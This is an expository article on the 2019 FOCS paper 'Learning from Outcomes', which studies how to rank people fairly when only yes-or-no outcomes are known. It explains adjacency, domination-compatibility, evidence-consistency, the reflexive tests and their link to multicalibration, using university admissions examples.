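# "Learning from Outcomes: Evidence-Based Rankings" by Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona

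## Ranking people when only yes-or-no outcomes are known

*Learning from Outcomes* is a theoretical computer science paper on algorithmic fairness. It studies how to rank people by their chance of success when the records show only who succeeded in the past. Cynthia Dwork, Michael P. Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy N. Rothblum and Gal Yona published it at the 2019 Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS). The paper consists of definitions, theorems and small constructed examples, with no experiments. Most of it concerns how a ranking must treat each of many overlapping groups to be fair, given the outcome data about them. That discussion depends on what it means for a ranking to be accurate, which is the subject of this section.

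The running example is a university that wants to rank its applicants by their probability of graduating within four years and admit the top 1,000. Its files describe each former student in detail and show whether the student graduated within four years, but they don't include the student's probability of doing so, such as 70 percent.

### The setting

Dwork and colleagues suppose that each person x has a true probability p*(x) of a positive outcome, and that the recorded outcome is one toss of a coin with that bias. People are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, and any "share of the population" is measured under that distribution. An algorithm receives labelled samples, each consisting of a person and a 0 or 1, but never receives the values of p*.

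People have long disputed whether a quantity like p* exists. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, works through examples such as a software report that puts a named person's likelihood of violence in the coming months at 26 percent. He concludes that the idea of one person's risk remains "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level", though people can still make practical use of it if they know the pitfalls. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona, 2020) points out that outcomes alone cannot settle whether the true probabilities are fractions or are all 0s and 1s. Suppose half the population is certain to succeed and the other half certain to fail, and no efficient computation on people's data can tell the halves apart. To any observer with limited computing power, the outcomes then look just as they would if everyone had probability 1/2. So p* is a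 working assumption in *Learning from Outcomes* (2019), which notes that all its results except one still hold if the actual outcomes replace p*. The exception is the theorem about choosing among rankings, described below.

A predictor is a function p that gives each person a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of p*. Its error, written ‖p − p*‖₁, is the average absolute difference between p and p* over the population.

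A ranking r gives each person the share of the population placed strictly ahead of them, so 0 is the top. Four applicants with a tie for second place have ranks 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Ties matter because the data may give no reason to place one person ahead of another. In the extreme case, everyone is tied at rank 0.

Any predictor yields a ranking, which the paper calls its induced ranking: sort people by score, highest first. In symbols,

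r(x) = Pr[p(x′) > p(x)],

where x′ is a random member of the population. Computing this exactly for one applicant could mean scoring everybody else. A random sample does nearly as well, and it needs no outcomes, only people to score: take the fraction of the sample whose scores beat the applicant's. With a sample of the order of log(1/βδ)/β², every estimated rank lies within β of the exact one with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimate may tie people whom the predictor separates, but it never puts them in the wrong order.

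A predictor is consistent with a ranking if it never scores a lower-ranked person above a higher-ranked one and gives tied people the same score. Many predictors are consistent with any one ranking, and a predictor that gives everyone the same score is consistent with every ranking.

A person's rank, unlike their score, depends on everyone else's scores, so errors about other people can push that person down the ranking. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a group S whose members all have a true probability of 1/3. Outside S, some people are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. A predictor could give every member of S the correct score of 1/3 and everyone else 1/2. S should rank below the certain successes and above the certain failures, but these scores place it below both. Comparing the scores in S with the outcomes in S would not reveal the error, because they agree.

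### Measuring the error of a ranking

The paper's first main point is that no algorithm can guarantee a ranking that is close, person by person, to the one p* induces. For any ε > 0, however small, suppose every true probability lies within ε/2 of 1/2, so that p*(x) = 1/2 + ξ(x) for tiny, distinct deviations ξ(x). The predictor p(x) = 1/2 − ξ(x) then has average error at most ε, but it ranks everyone in the reverse of the true order, so the person who should be at rank 0 comes last. Labelled outcomes can at best determine p* to within some small average error, so they cannot rule out this reversal.

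Trained models do show this sensitivity, which Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024) regard as the 2019 paper's motivating example. In *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, they trained pairs of neural networks on the same task and sorted sets of thirty people by each network's predictions. At least one person changed place in about 95 percent of the comparisons on US census data, and 68 percent on data about students dropping out. One swapped pair is enough to count, so the figures do not show how far anyone moved. They also prove that if a deterministic rule for turning predictions into a ranking always keeps the effect of small changes in the predictions small, it must ignore the predictions altogether. Under a deterministic rule, a person either holds a given place or does not, so the ranking can change only in jumps, and a rule without jumps gives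 the same ranking whatever the predictions are. Devic and colleagues respond by randomising the ranking.

Dwork and colleagues keep rankings deterministic and change the measure of error. In the reversed example, neither order seems unreasonable because the people are nearly equal. They therefore measure how well a ranking can be made to fit p*, rather than how far people have moved. A ranking is ε-adjacent to p* if some predictor consistent with it has average error at most ε. In the near-equal population, every ranking is ε-adjacent to p*, because the constant score 1/2 is consistent with every ranking and differs from p* by at most ε/2 for each person.

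A measure this lenient might not separate good rankings from bad ones, so the paper tests it on a population made up of two equal-sized groups, S with true probability 3/4 and T with 1/4. Any ranking that places all of S ahead of all of T is 0-adjacent. The order within each group doesn't matter, nor should it, because everyone in a group has the same true probability. Suppose instead that the lowest-ranked fifth of S swaps places with the highest-ranked fifth of T. A consistent predictor must now score those members of T at least as high as the members of S behind them. For each such pair, the two errors add up to at least 1/2, and the lowest achievable average error over the population is 0.05. Placing all of T ahead of S raises it to 1/4.

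It cannot exceed 1/4 in this population, because a constant score of 1/2 already achieves that. As a result, a thorough random shuffle of the two groups scores exactly as badly as a complete reversal. Adjacency measures how much true information about p* an ordering carries, and it does not penalise misinformation beyond the loss of that information.

### From a ranking back to probabilities

An experienced doctor who hears that a patient is in the top tenth for risk can estimate a rough probability from what happened to earlier patients in that group. Dwork and colleagues turn this into a procedure with a guarantee, which takes a ranking and some labelled outcomes and returns a predictor.

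The procedure works on rank levels (the paper calls them "quantiles"), each consisting of all the people who share one rank. In a ranking without ties, each level holds one person, and a single yes-or-no outcome gives almost no information about a success rate. So the first step merges neighbouring levels until each holds at least a share γ/2 of the population, which leaves at most 2/γ levels. The second step assigns everyone in a merged level the success rate observed there. If the ranking was ε-adjacent to p*, the resulting predictor has average error at most 2ε + 2γ, apart from sampling error. On the order of log(1/δ)/γ⁴ labelled samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the rates.

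The γ in the bound comes from merging. Replacing the best consistent predictor's scores within each merged level by their median adds error of at most γ. Scores never rise as one moves down the ranking, and they lie between 0 and 1, so the spreads within the levels sum to at most 1. A level of moderate size adds error of at most γ times its spread, so these levels add at most γ in total. A merged level can be much larger only if it contains one large tie, on which the predictor was already constant. After merging, some predictor that is constant on each level is therefore within ε + γ of p*.

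The factor of 2 arises because outcomes reveal the mean of the true probabilities p* in each level, which is its success rate, but not their median. Assigning each level its median would minimise the average absolute error. By the paper's lemma, using the mean instead at most doubles this error. On any level, the mean of p* is no farther from a given constant than the individual values of p* are on average. By the triangle inequality, the values are therefore at most twice as far from their mean, on average, as they are from that constant, which can be the median.

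That doubling is unavoidable when the sample is too small to include the same person twice. Suppose the ranking puts everyone at rank 0 in two possible worlds. In the first, every person has true probability ε. In the second, a random fraction ε of people have probability 1 and the rest have 0. Without repeated people, labelled data from the two worlds look identical, so an algorithm has to give the same answer in both. The ranking is 0-adjacent in the first world, so an algorithm whose error is bounded by some multiple of the adjacency must answer "ε for everyone". In the second world that answer has average error 2ε − 2ε², while scoring everyone 0 would have average error of only about ε. The ratio is 1.98 when ε is 0.01 and approaches 2 as ε shrinks, so no constant below 2 can multiply ε in the guarantee.

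The new predictor need not be consistent with the ranking it came from, since a lower level may have a higher success rate. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013) had already proved a similar result in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*. Narasimhan and Agarwal's construction does preserve the order, because it fits the outcomes with the best function that never decreases as the ranking score rises. They also judge a ranking differently, by how often it misorders a random pair of one success and one failure, and they measure the resulting probabilities by squared error. Both results suggest that someone with a good ranking and a little outcome data can get usable probabilities without learning them from scratch.

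### Choosing the best ranking from a class

So far the ranking was given. Suppose instead that there is a finite class R of candidates, say the rankings induced by a few thousand scoring formulas, and the task is to pick a good one using outcomes. The paper's first theorem covers this case. If R contains some ε-adjacent ranking, then with a number of labelled samples of order

log(|R|/δ)/γ⁵,

up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm finds a ranking in R that is (3ε + γ)-adjacent, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nothing requires ε to be small; the promise is relative to the best that R has to offer.

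The authors call it an "Occam's Razor" theorem, after a family of results in learning theory in which the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The standard proof is short. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct", the usual formal model), one scores each candidate classifier separately, by counting its mistakes on the sample, and picks the one with the fewest.

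This fails for rankings, as the population of certain successes and certain failures shows. If we rank that population at random, about half the people at every level succeed. We would see the same thing if everyone's true probability of success were 1/2, and then any ranking, including a random one, would be flawless. But for this population the random ranking is nearly useless, because every predictor consistent with it has an average error of about 1/2. The ranking and outcomes look the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them using any score computed from those alone.

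A second ranking can reveal that a random ranking is inaccurate. Suppose the random ranking splits the population into an upper and a lower half, and an accurate ranking splits it into successes and failures. Together, the two splits give four cells, each with about a quarter of the population. In each half of the random ranking, one cell has a success rate of 100 percent and the other has a rate of 0. A predictor that must give everyone in a half the same score cannot come close to both rates. A predictor based on the accurate ranking can match the rates in all four cells by giving successes a score of 1 and failures a score of 0.

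The algorithm does this for every pair. It merges the small levels of each ranking, intersects the levels of each pair (q, r), and estimates the success rate in each cell. Write p_qr for the predictor that gives everyone the rate of their cell. The loss of a ranking q is then

L(q) = min over p consistent with q, of max over r in R, of ‖p_qr − p‖₁,

which means that one predictor consistent with q has to stay close to the cell rates whichever partner r the algorithm crosses q with. The algorithm returns the ranking with the smallest estimated loss.

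The proof uses the best ranking in R, the one that is ε-adjacent. Its loss is at most ε plus a multiple of γ, because averaging p* over cells never moves it farther from a predictor that is constant on those cells. The winner q has a loss no larger than that, so when the algorithm crosses q with the best ranking, some predictor consistent with q lies within about ε of the cell rates. Because the cells subdivide the best ranking's levels, the argument of the previous section shows that the cell rates lie within 2ε + 2γ of p*. Adding the two distances gives 3ε plus a multiple of γ, and starting with a smaller γ absorbs the multiple. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the best ranking, as long as it is in R, because every other ranking is checked against it.

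Each pair of rankings produces on the order of 1/γ² cells, and the algorithm can ignore any cell with less than a share γ³ of the population, which adds a total error of order γ. Each remaining cell needs around 1/γ² samples for an accurate rate, and landing in the smallest of them once takes about 1/γ³ draws from the population. The data needed therefore grows as 1/γ⁵, so halving γ multiplies it by 32. At γ = 0.1 this factor is 100,000, before constants and logarithms, so the theorem is better read as showing what is possible than as a practical method.

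Enlarging the class R takes relatively little extra data, but the running time grows polynomially in |R|. R also cannot include every strict ordering of n people, because log|R| would then be about n log n and the bound would require more samples than there are people. Dwork and colleagues describe the result as a bit weaker than its PAC counterpart and say that this is unavoidable.

### What an accurate ranking can still get wrong

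Even when ε is small, an ε-adjacent ranking can do serious harm. Suppose a share ε of the population is certain to succeed, everyone else has a true probability of 0.01, and a ranking places the certain successes last. Scoring everyone 0.01 is consistent with this ranking and wrong only for the share ε, so the ranking is ε-adjacent.

Suppose 1,000 of the university's 20,000 applicants are certain to graduate in four years. The ranking that puts those 1,000 at the bottom is 0.05-adjacent. If the university admits the first 1,000 applicants in this ranking, it can expect about ten of them to graduate in four years, and it rejects everyone who was certain to. The theorem on choosing from a class does not prevent this, because it allows an average error of 3ε + γ, all of which may fall on one group.

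Outcome data would expose this particular mistake. Among past students like the 1,000 at the bottom, everyone graduated, while among those like the applicants ranked above them, one in a hundred did. Yes-or-no records give reliable averages over sizeable groups, even when they provide almost no information about a single person, and the paper's two fairness tests compare a ranking with those averages.

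## Two tests of a ranking against group outcomes

An algorithm can't learn enough about any one person from outcomes to guarantee each applicant a fair place, so Dwork and colleagues protect groups instead. They fix in advance a collection C of groups, which may overlap. For example, C might include the applicants from one high school, the applicants over 25, and the applicants over 25 from that school. A group's true average is the mean of p* over its members, and it can be estimated from the outcomes of similar past students. With 400 such students, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. Both tests compare a ranking with these true averages and allow an error of α, called the slack. Domination-compatibility compares the groups two at a time, while evidence-consistency covers all of them together.

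### When a ranking favours one group over another

For example, eight applicants, four from group S and four from group T, might be ranked in the order S T S S T T S T. The table gives the share of each group ranked above each possible cut-off.

| Places above the cut-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of S | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
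| Share of T | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Wherever the university draws the line, at least as large a share of S as of T ranks above it. In the paper's terms, S dominates T. A looser version allows T to be ahead by up to γ: S γ-dominates T if, for every τ between 0 and 1,

Pr[r(x) < τ | x in S] + γ ≥ Pr[r(x) < τ | x in T].

Plain domination is the case γ = 0.

For groups of equal size, domination can also be described as a matching. S dominates T when each member of S can be paired with a different member of T who ranks no higher. In the example, the applicants in places 1, 3, 4 and 7 pair with those in places 2, 5, 6 and 8, respectively. For γ-domination, one may first discard a share γ of each group. The paper defines domination with cut-offs because they also work for groups that differ in size or share members.

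Domination limits what scores a ranking can support. Write p(S) for the average score that a predictor p gives the members of S, and p*(S) for the true average. The paper's lemma states that if S γ-dominates T, then every predictor p consistent with the ranking has

p(S) + γ ≥ p(T).

The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over v from 0 to 1, of the fraction of people for whom it exceeds v. A consistent predictor respects the ranking's order and ties, so the people it scores above v are exactly those ahead of some cut-off. The fraction of T ahead of any cut-off exceeds the fraction of S ahead of it by at most γ, so integrating over v gives p(T) − p(S) ≤ γ.

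The converse also holds. If the share of T above some cut-off exceeds the share of S above it by more than γ, a predictor can score everyone above that cut-off 1 and everyone below it 0. This predictor is consistent with the ranking and puts T's average more than γ above S's. So S γ-dominates T exactly when no consistent predictor puts T's average more than γ above S's.

### Domination-compatibility

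Suppose the true average is 0.25 in S and 0.75 in T, so T's members are three times as likely to graduate. By the lemma, every predictor consistent with the ranking S T S S T T S T still gives S at least as high an average as T. Dwork and colleagues consider such a reversal blatant discrimination, because the ranking either undervalues T or overvalues S.

A ranking is domination-compatible with slack α if, for all groups S and T in C and every γ ≥ 0,

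S γ-dominates T implies p*(S) + γ + α ≥ p*(T).

In the example, S dominates T with γ = 0, so the condition becomes 0.25 + α ≥ 0.75. The ranking fails this condition for any α below 0.5.

Without γ, the university could avoid failing the test by swapping the top two applicants, because a member of T would then come first and S would no longer dominate T outright. But S still 0.25-dominates T after the swap, and the condition 0.25 + 0.25 + α ≥ 0.75 fails for any slack α below 0.25, so the swap only reduces the violation.

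Equivalently, if T's true average is higher than S's by d, then T must be ahead of S by at least d − α at some cut-off. That cut-off need not be the one the university uses for admission. In the order S S T T T T S S, with the same true averages, the top six positions contain all of T and half of S. T is ahead by 0.5 there, so the ranking passes even with α = 0. But a university with two places would admit only members of S.

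That outcome must be wrong here, although a group with a lower average can sometimes contain the strongest applicants. If the order were right, the two leading members of S would have true probabilities at least as high as anyone's in T, and so at least 0.75. The average in S would then be at least 0.375, not 0.25. Domination-compatibility doesn't detect the contradiction because it uses only the difference between the two averages.

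### Evidence-consistency

The paper's other test uses the averages themselves. A ranking is evidence-consistent with slack α if there is a single consistent predictor p such that, for every group S in C,

|p*(S) − p(S)| ≤ α.

The order S S T T T T S S fails this test when the slack α is zero, as the calculation above shows. The original order, S T S S T T S T, fails for any α below 0.25. Every consistent predictor has p(S) ≥ p(T), but the test requires p(S) to be at most 0.25 + α and p(T) to be at least 0.75 − α. All three conditions can hold only if α is at least 0.25. When α is exactly 0.25, a score of 0.5 for everyone satisfies them.

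If a ranking passes, nobody can refute it using the averages of the groups in C, because at least one set of probabilities fits both the ranking and those averages. Dwork and colleagues call such a ranking a plausible candidate for the one p* induces. If the list of groups is finite, an auditor can look for the predictor by solving a system of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the predictor's scores, one for each rank level. The scores must never increase from a higher rank to a lower one, and each group's average score must be within α of its target.

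Evidence-consistency with slack α implies domination-compatibility with slack 2α. Suppose S γ-dominates T and p is the predictor that matches the group averages. Then

p*(S) ≥ p(S) − α ≥ p(T) − γ − α ≥ p*(T) − γ − 2α.

The first and last steps use the match between p and the true averages, and the middle step uses the lemma. (The lemma appears with the sign of γ reversed in the printed proof and in a later proof in the same section of the paper, but both theorems hold with the original sign.) The factor of 2 cannot be improved, because the order S T S S T T S T passes evidence-consistency at slack 0.25 but passes domination-compatibility only at slack 0.5 or more.

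### Why domination-compatibility is weaker

Dwork and colleagues use a population of 100 people to show that the converse of the implication is false. Groups A and B have 50 members each. Everyone in B is certain to succeed. Ten members of A, called A′, are certain to fail, and the other 40 each have a true probability of 1/2 of succeeding. A third group, M, consists of A′ and ten members of B, called B′. The paper calls this group C, but it is renamed here to avoid confusion with the collection. The true averages are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for M.

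The ranking puts the 40 members of B outside B′ first, then the 20 members of M tied at one rank, then the 40 members of A outside A′. It is domination-compatible with zero slack. B is ahead of A by 80 percentage points at some cut-off, and the same is true of M over A and of B over M. The true averages differ by only 60 points for B and A, 10 for M and A, and 50 for B and M.

The ranking is not evidence-consistent for small slack α. All of M must receive a single score m. Even if the top 40 people score 1, B's average is only 0.8 + 0.2m, so bringing it within α of 1 requires m ≥ 1 − 5α. Matching M's own average to within α requires m ≤ 0.5 + α. Both can hold only if α is at least 1/12, or about 0.083. At α = 1/12, a suitable predictor exists, with scores of 1 for the top 40, 7/12 for M and 17/48 for the rest, so the ranking fails the test exactly when α is below 1/12. The paper gives 0.1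 instead of 1/12 because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the separation between the two tests.

To explain the gap, the paper introduces a condition called pairwise-consistency. For every two groups S and T in C, some consistent predictor p must get the difference between them right to within α:

|(p*(T) − p*(S)) − (p(T) − p(S))| ≤ α.

This is equivalent to domination-compatibility, with the same α. One direction follows from the lemma. If S γ-dominates T, then p(T) − p(S) is at most γ, so the true difference is at most γ + α. For the other direction, suppose T's true average is higher by d. If d is at most α, a constant score suffices. Otherwise, by domination-compatibility, there is a cut-off where the share of T above it exceeds the share of S above it by some Δ of at least d − α. If everyone below the cut-off gets a score of 0 and everyone above it gets a score of e, the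 predicted difference is eΔ. If Δ is at most d, setting e = 1 gives a difference within α of d. If Δ is larger, setting e = d/Δ gives exactly d.

Pairwise-consistency is weaker than evidence-consistency in two ways. It requires only the difference between two groups' averages to be right, not the averages themselves, and it allows a different predictor for each pair. The 100-person ranking, with M tied, passes because of the first. No predictor consistent with the ranking gives both B and M their true averages, but one that gives the top 40 people a score of 1 and everyone in M a score of 0.375 puts B's average at 0.875, which exceeds M's by the true difference of 0.5.

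Breaking the tie in M shows what the freedom to change predictors allows. Rank B′ just ahead of A′ and leave everyone else in place. Now each pair of groups has a consistent predictor that matches both averages exactly:

- For A and B, score everyone in B 1 and everyone in A 0.4.
- For A and M, score everyone in B 0.6 and everyone in A 0.4.
- For B and M, score everyone in B 1 and everyone in A 0.

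But no single predictor can match all three averages. To match B's average, it must give B′ scores near 1, and to match M's, it must then give A′ scores near 0. The rest of A ranks behind A′ and can score no higher, so A's average is near 0 instead of 0.4. Matching all three remains impossible for any slack below 0.05.

A university that had to satisfy only domination-compatibility could defend this ranking against every complaint if it could give different probabilities in response to different complaints. Asked about A and M, it would say that the members of B′ have a 60 percent chance of graduating. Asked about B and M, it would say that they are certain to graduate. Evidence-consistency requires the university to keep each person's chance the same in every answer.

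### Who chooses the groups

Neither test guarantees anything for a group outside C. The ranking that puts 1,000 applicants who are certain to graduate behind 19,000 who each have a 1 percent chance fails both tests if C contains those two groups. It passes both if C contains only the whole applicant pool.

Someone therefore has to decide what goes into C, and Dwork and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well by drawing up a list. Well-meaning designers may not know about some kinds of discrimination, and the number of categories that might matter is daunting. Dwork and colleagues also think it wrong to leave the task to the people affected, who may lack the resources or power to insist on being included, or may have absorbed stereotypes about themselves and not recognise their treatment as oppression.

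They define C as the collection of every sufficiently large group whose membership can be determined from a person's data by a procedure of limited complexity, such as a small decision tree. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to predictors. One example in that paper is the class of groups defined by any combination of four attributes. If an application file has 50 yes-or-no entries, there are about 3.7 million ways to choose four and specify the answers. Nobody has to name any of these groups or argue that it deserves protection, and many have no direct connection to race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

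Testing a ranking against every possible group would be too strict. One such group is everyone who happens to succeed, which has a 100 percent success rate by definition, but nobody could have identified it beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold an algorithm responsible only for groups that it could have identified efficiently from the data it had. They imagine an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a group that did better than predicted. The group's members may have been lucky, or the algorithm may have underestimated their chances.

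In practice, the collection of groups is often small. In its experiments on multicalibration, the related requirement for predictors, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a fixed list of interpretable groups, 13 of them for a dataset of about 448,000 online comments. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) objects that multicalibration may overlook groups nobody chose beforehand, which is a reasonable concern when the list is that short. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) checks every subgroup in the dataset and makes no prediction where it cannot satisfy them all. This approach is hard to apply to a ranking, because a ranking has to place everyone.

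A richer C cannot make up for information missing from the data. For example, Dwork and colleagues compare a wealthy school that offers advanced placement courses (university-level classes taken in high school) with an impoverished one that may not. Students at the poorer school who would excel in such courses may have no way to show it, and no algorithm can recover that information if the data don't contain it.

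Suppose the wealthy school and the poor school are the same size, and in each of them half the students have a 90 percent chance of graduating from university and half have a 30 percent chance. Course records distinguish the two halves at the wealthy school, but all the files from the poor school look alike. A ranking can put the wealthy school's strong students first with a score of 0.9, everyone from the poor school next in a tie at 0.6, and the wealthy school's weaker students last at 0.3. For every group that anyone can define from the files, the average score matches the true average chance of graduating, so the ranking passes both tests. A university that used this ranking and had room for a quarter of the applicants would admit nobody from the poor school, though half of the strong applicants are there.

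To detect such gaps in the evidence, the paper suggests measuring how much the share of each group's members who rank in the top tenth varies among evidence-consistent rankings. A large variation means the data do not reliably capture the group's qualifications. In the example, another evidence-consistent ranking puts a random half of the poor school first, with a score of 0.9, then the wealthy school's strong students with the same score, then everyone else. If a lottery breaks the ties, the poor school's share rises from zero to 20 percent, which reveals the problem. But the wealthy school's share falls from 20 percent to zero, even though its files are informative, because one group's places depend on everyone else's. The measure can therefore detect missing evidence without identifying which group lacks it.

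Better files would help the poor school's students, but not people whose outcomes themselves reflect unfair treatment. A woman may be less likely to succeed at a news organisation that is hostile to women than at a supportive one, and p* includes that disadvantage. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, study when an algorithm can learn, from real outcomes alone, predictions for a world in which a stated rule has corrected the probabilities. It cannot do so if the rule adds 0.2 to the probability of everyone in a group, up to a maximum of 1. If all members have a probability of 1/2, their corrected average is 0.7. If a random half are certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail, it is 0.6, and outcome data cannot distinguish the two cases. The algorithm can learn the corrected predictions if the rule moves each probability the same fraction of the way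 towards 1, because the corrected average then depends only on the original average, which can be estimated from outcomes.

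## Protecting groups that the ranking itself creates

Both tests cover only the groups in C, which are fixed before the ranking exists. But a ranking also creates groups, such as everyone tied at the top, and unfairness can arise through those groups.

### A bad ranking that passes both tests

Suppose the university's 20,000 applicants fall into two equal groups. Everyone in S has a true probability of 0.8 and everyone in S′ has 0.5, so S belongs first. Dwork and colleagues consider a ranking that puts an arbitrary half of S′ first, then all of S, then the rest of S′, with ties inside each block. If C contains only S and S′, this ranking is evidence-consistent with zero slack, because scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the three blocks are consistent with it and average 0.8 in S and 0.5 in S′. It is therefore also domination-compatible with zero slack. If the university had 1,000 places, it would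 fill them all from S′ and could expect 500 graduates, instead of the 800 it could expect from S.

Adding more groups to C in advance does not solve the problem. If coin tosses determine which members of S′ go to the top, any large group chosen beforehand will contain about as many promoted members of S′ as demoted ones. The scores 1, 0.8 and 0 will therefore still give that group almost the right average.

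Once the ranking exists, the university can detect the problem by applying it to former students. It finds that half of those in the top block graduated, compared with 80 percent of those in the next block, S. A predictor consistent with the ranking must score the top block at least as high as S. To match both graduation rates to within α, it must score the top block at most 0.5 + α and S at least 0.8 − α, so α must be at least 0.15. Domination-compatibility, extended to the blocks, fails for any slack below 0.3, because the top block dominates S even though its true average is 0.3 lower.

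The same error can arise without any intent to manipulate. Suppose S and S′ overlap, and the university knows only that their average success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. A natural ranking puts people who are only in S first, then people in both groups, then people who are only in S′. But the people in both may be the strongest. If the overlap contains half of each group, the true probabilities could be 1 in the overlap, 0.6 in the rest of S and 0 in the rest of S′. The overlap was not in C, but the ranking has made it a rank level, so the university can now check the overlap's success rate.

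### Why adding the rank levels is not enough

Dwork and colleagues show that even with the rank levels added to C, a ranking can be right about a majority and wrong about a minority. In their example, a majority T makes up 80 percent of the population and a minority S the other 20 percent. In each group, half the members are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail. The ranking has two levels, with T's successes and S's failures in the top level and T's failures and S's successes in the bottom.

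The true average is 0.5 in each group, and it is 0.8 in the top level and 0.2 in the bottom level. Scoring the top level 0.8 and the bottom level 0.2 matches all four averages exactly, so the ranking passes both tests with zero slack, even with the levels added to C. Yet a university that admitted the top half would take every member of S certain to fail and reject every member certain to succeed.

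The error appears only in the intersections of groups and levels. The members of S in the top level have a true average of 0, and those in the bottom level have a true average of 1. Once these intersections count as groups, domination-compatibility fails for any slack below 1. Evidence-consistency fails for any slack below 0.5, because S's failures and T's successes share a rank and so must have the same score.

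### The reflexive tests

Dwork and colleagues therefore divide every group in C, and the population as a whole, into one piece per rank level. A ranking is reflexively evidence-consistent with slack α if one consistent predictor matches the true average of every piece to within α. It is reflexively domination-compatible with slack α if the pieces satisfy domination-compatibility with that slack.

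Very small pieces can't be checked against a sample, so if the ranking has s levels, the definitions ignore any piece that holds less than an α/s fraction of its group. Together, the ignored pieces make up less than an α fraction of the group. If no pieces are ignored, a ranking that satisfies the reflexive version of evidence-consistency also satisfies the ordinary one, because a group's average is a weighted average of its pieces' averages.

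All members of a piece share one rank, so a piece dominates every piece at its own rank or lower. It γ-dominates a piece ranked above it only if γ is 1, and then the compatibility condition holds automatically. Reflexive domination-compatibility therefore means that no piece has a true average more than α below that of another piece at the same rank or lower.

### Why the two reflexive tests are equivalent

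The ordinary tests differ in strength, but the reflexive ones are equivalent up to a factor of two in the slack. Applying the earlier theorem to pieces instead of groups proves one direction, that reflexive evidence-consistency with slack α implies reflexive domination-compatibility with slack 2α.

For the other direction, suppose a ranking is reflexively domination-compatible with slack α and has no pieces small enough to ignore. Score each rank level by the lowest true average among that level and all the levels above it. This predictor is consistent with the ranking, because it gives tied people the same score and its scores never rise as one moves down. It remains to check that the score q of any piece P is within α of P's true average:

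- **q is not too low.** It equals the true average of some level at or above P. That level dominates P, so q ≥ p*(P) − α.
- **q is not too high.** It is at most the true average of P's own level. P shares a rank with that level and so dominates it, which gives q ≤ p*(P) + α.

The ranking is therefore reflexively evidence-consistent with the same slack α.

Each piece has only one rank and so only one score, unlike the groups in the earlier counterexamples, which were spread over several ranks. Comparing pieces two at a time is therefore enough to determine a single set of scores.

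The proof gives a sharper result if each level's score is the lowest true average among all the pieces at or above it, not just among the whole levels. The score of a piece is then never above its true average and at most α below it. Adding α/2 to every score, with a cap at 1, reduces the error to at most α/2. So if there are no pieces to ignore, the smallest slack at which a ranking is reflexively domination-compatible is exactly twice the smallest at which it is reflexively evidence-consistent. The examples above fit this, with slacks of 0.3 and 0.15 in one and 1 and 0.5 in the other.

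### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

To find a ranking that passes the tests, Dwork and colleagues learn a predictor and sort people by score. For the ordinary tests, the predictor only has to be multiaccurate, meaning its average score on each group in C is within α of the true average. Its ranking is then evidence-consistent with slack α, because the predictor itself is the one the definition requires. But the scores 1, 0.8 and 0 are multiaccurate on S and S′, so multiaccuracy does not rule out the bad ranking.

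The reflexive tests need multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced. A predictor is calibrated if people with a score of v succeed at a rate of about v. It is multicalibrated if this holds to within α in every group in C and in the whole population, again ignoring very small pieces. The scores 1, 0.8 and 0 fail badly because only half the people with a score of 1 succeed.

When people are sorted by score, two people share a rank exactly when they share a score. So the members of a group who share a score are also the members who share a rank, and both definitions compare that score with those members' true average. A multicalibrated predictor with slack α therefore induces a reflexively evidence-consistent ranking with slack α.

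The converse needs a small adjustment because a predictor consistent with a ranking may give several rank levels the same score, which merges pieces that the ranking keeps apart. With α = 0.1 and 100 rank levels, the ranking test does not cover any piece below 0.1 percent of its group. If 99 such pieces each hold 0.09 percent of the group and share a score, the merged piece holds almost 9 percent. Calibration would then cover it, though nothing has guaranteed its average. Moving scores by at most ε, without changing the order, gives each rank level its own score and keeps the pieces separate. The adjusted predictor is multicalibrated with slack α + ε, for any ε > 0.

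Learning a ranking that passes the reflexive tests is thus essentially the same task as learning a multicalibrated predictor. Dwork and colleagues also expect such a ranking to be accurate overall if C is rich enough. If C contained a group for each narrow band of true probabilities, everyone in a piece of such a group would have nearly the same true probability, and the score would have to be close to it. Real collections are not this rich, because nobody can identify those bands from the files.

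### The learning loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues learn both kinds of predictor by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Look for a group in C whose average score differs from its success rate by more than α. For multicalibration, look for such a gap among a group's members at one score.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the gap d, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

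The loop ends because every shift reduces the mean squared distance between the scores and p*. Write e for p* minus the score. Among the people whose scores move, e has average d, and the shift changes e² to (e − d)². The reduction is 2de − d², which averages 2d² − d² = d². Over the whole population, the mean squared error falls by

(share of the population shifted) × d².

It starts at no more than 1/4, because no true probability is farther than 1/2 from 0.5. If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population and the estimated rates are exact, the loop for multiaccuracy makes at most 1/(4γα²) shifts, or 2,000 when γ and α are both 0.05. Multicalibration takes more shifts because its pieces can be much smaller than the groups. The algorithm sorts scores into bands to keep the pieces from becoming tiny, which limits the number of shifts to at most order 1/(α⁴γ). Neither bound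 depends on the number of groups in C.

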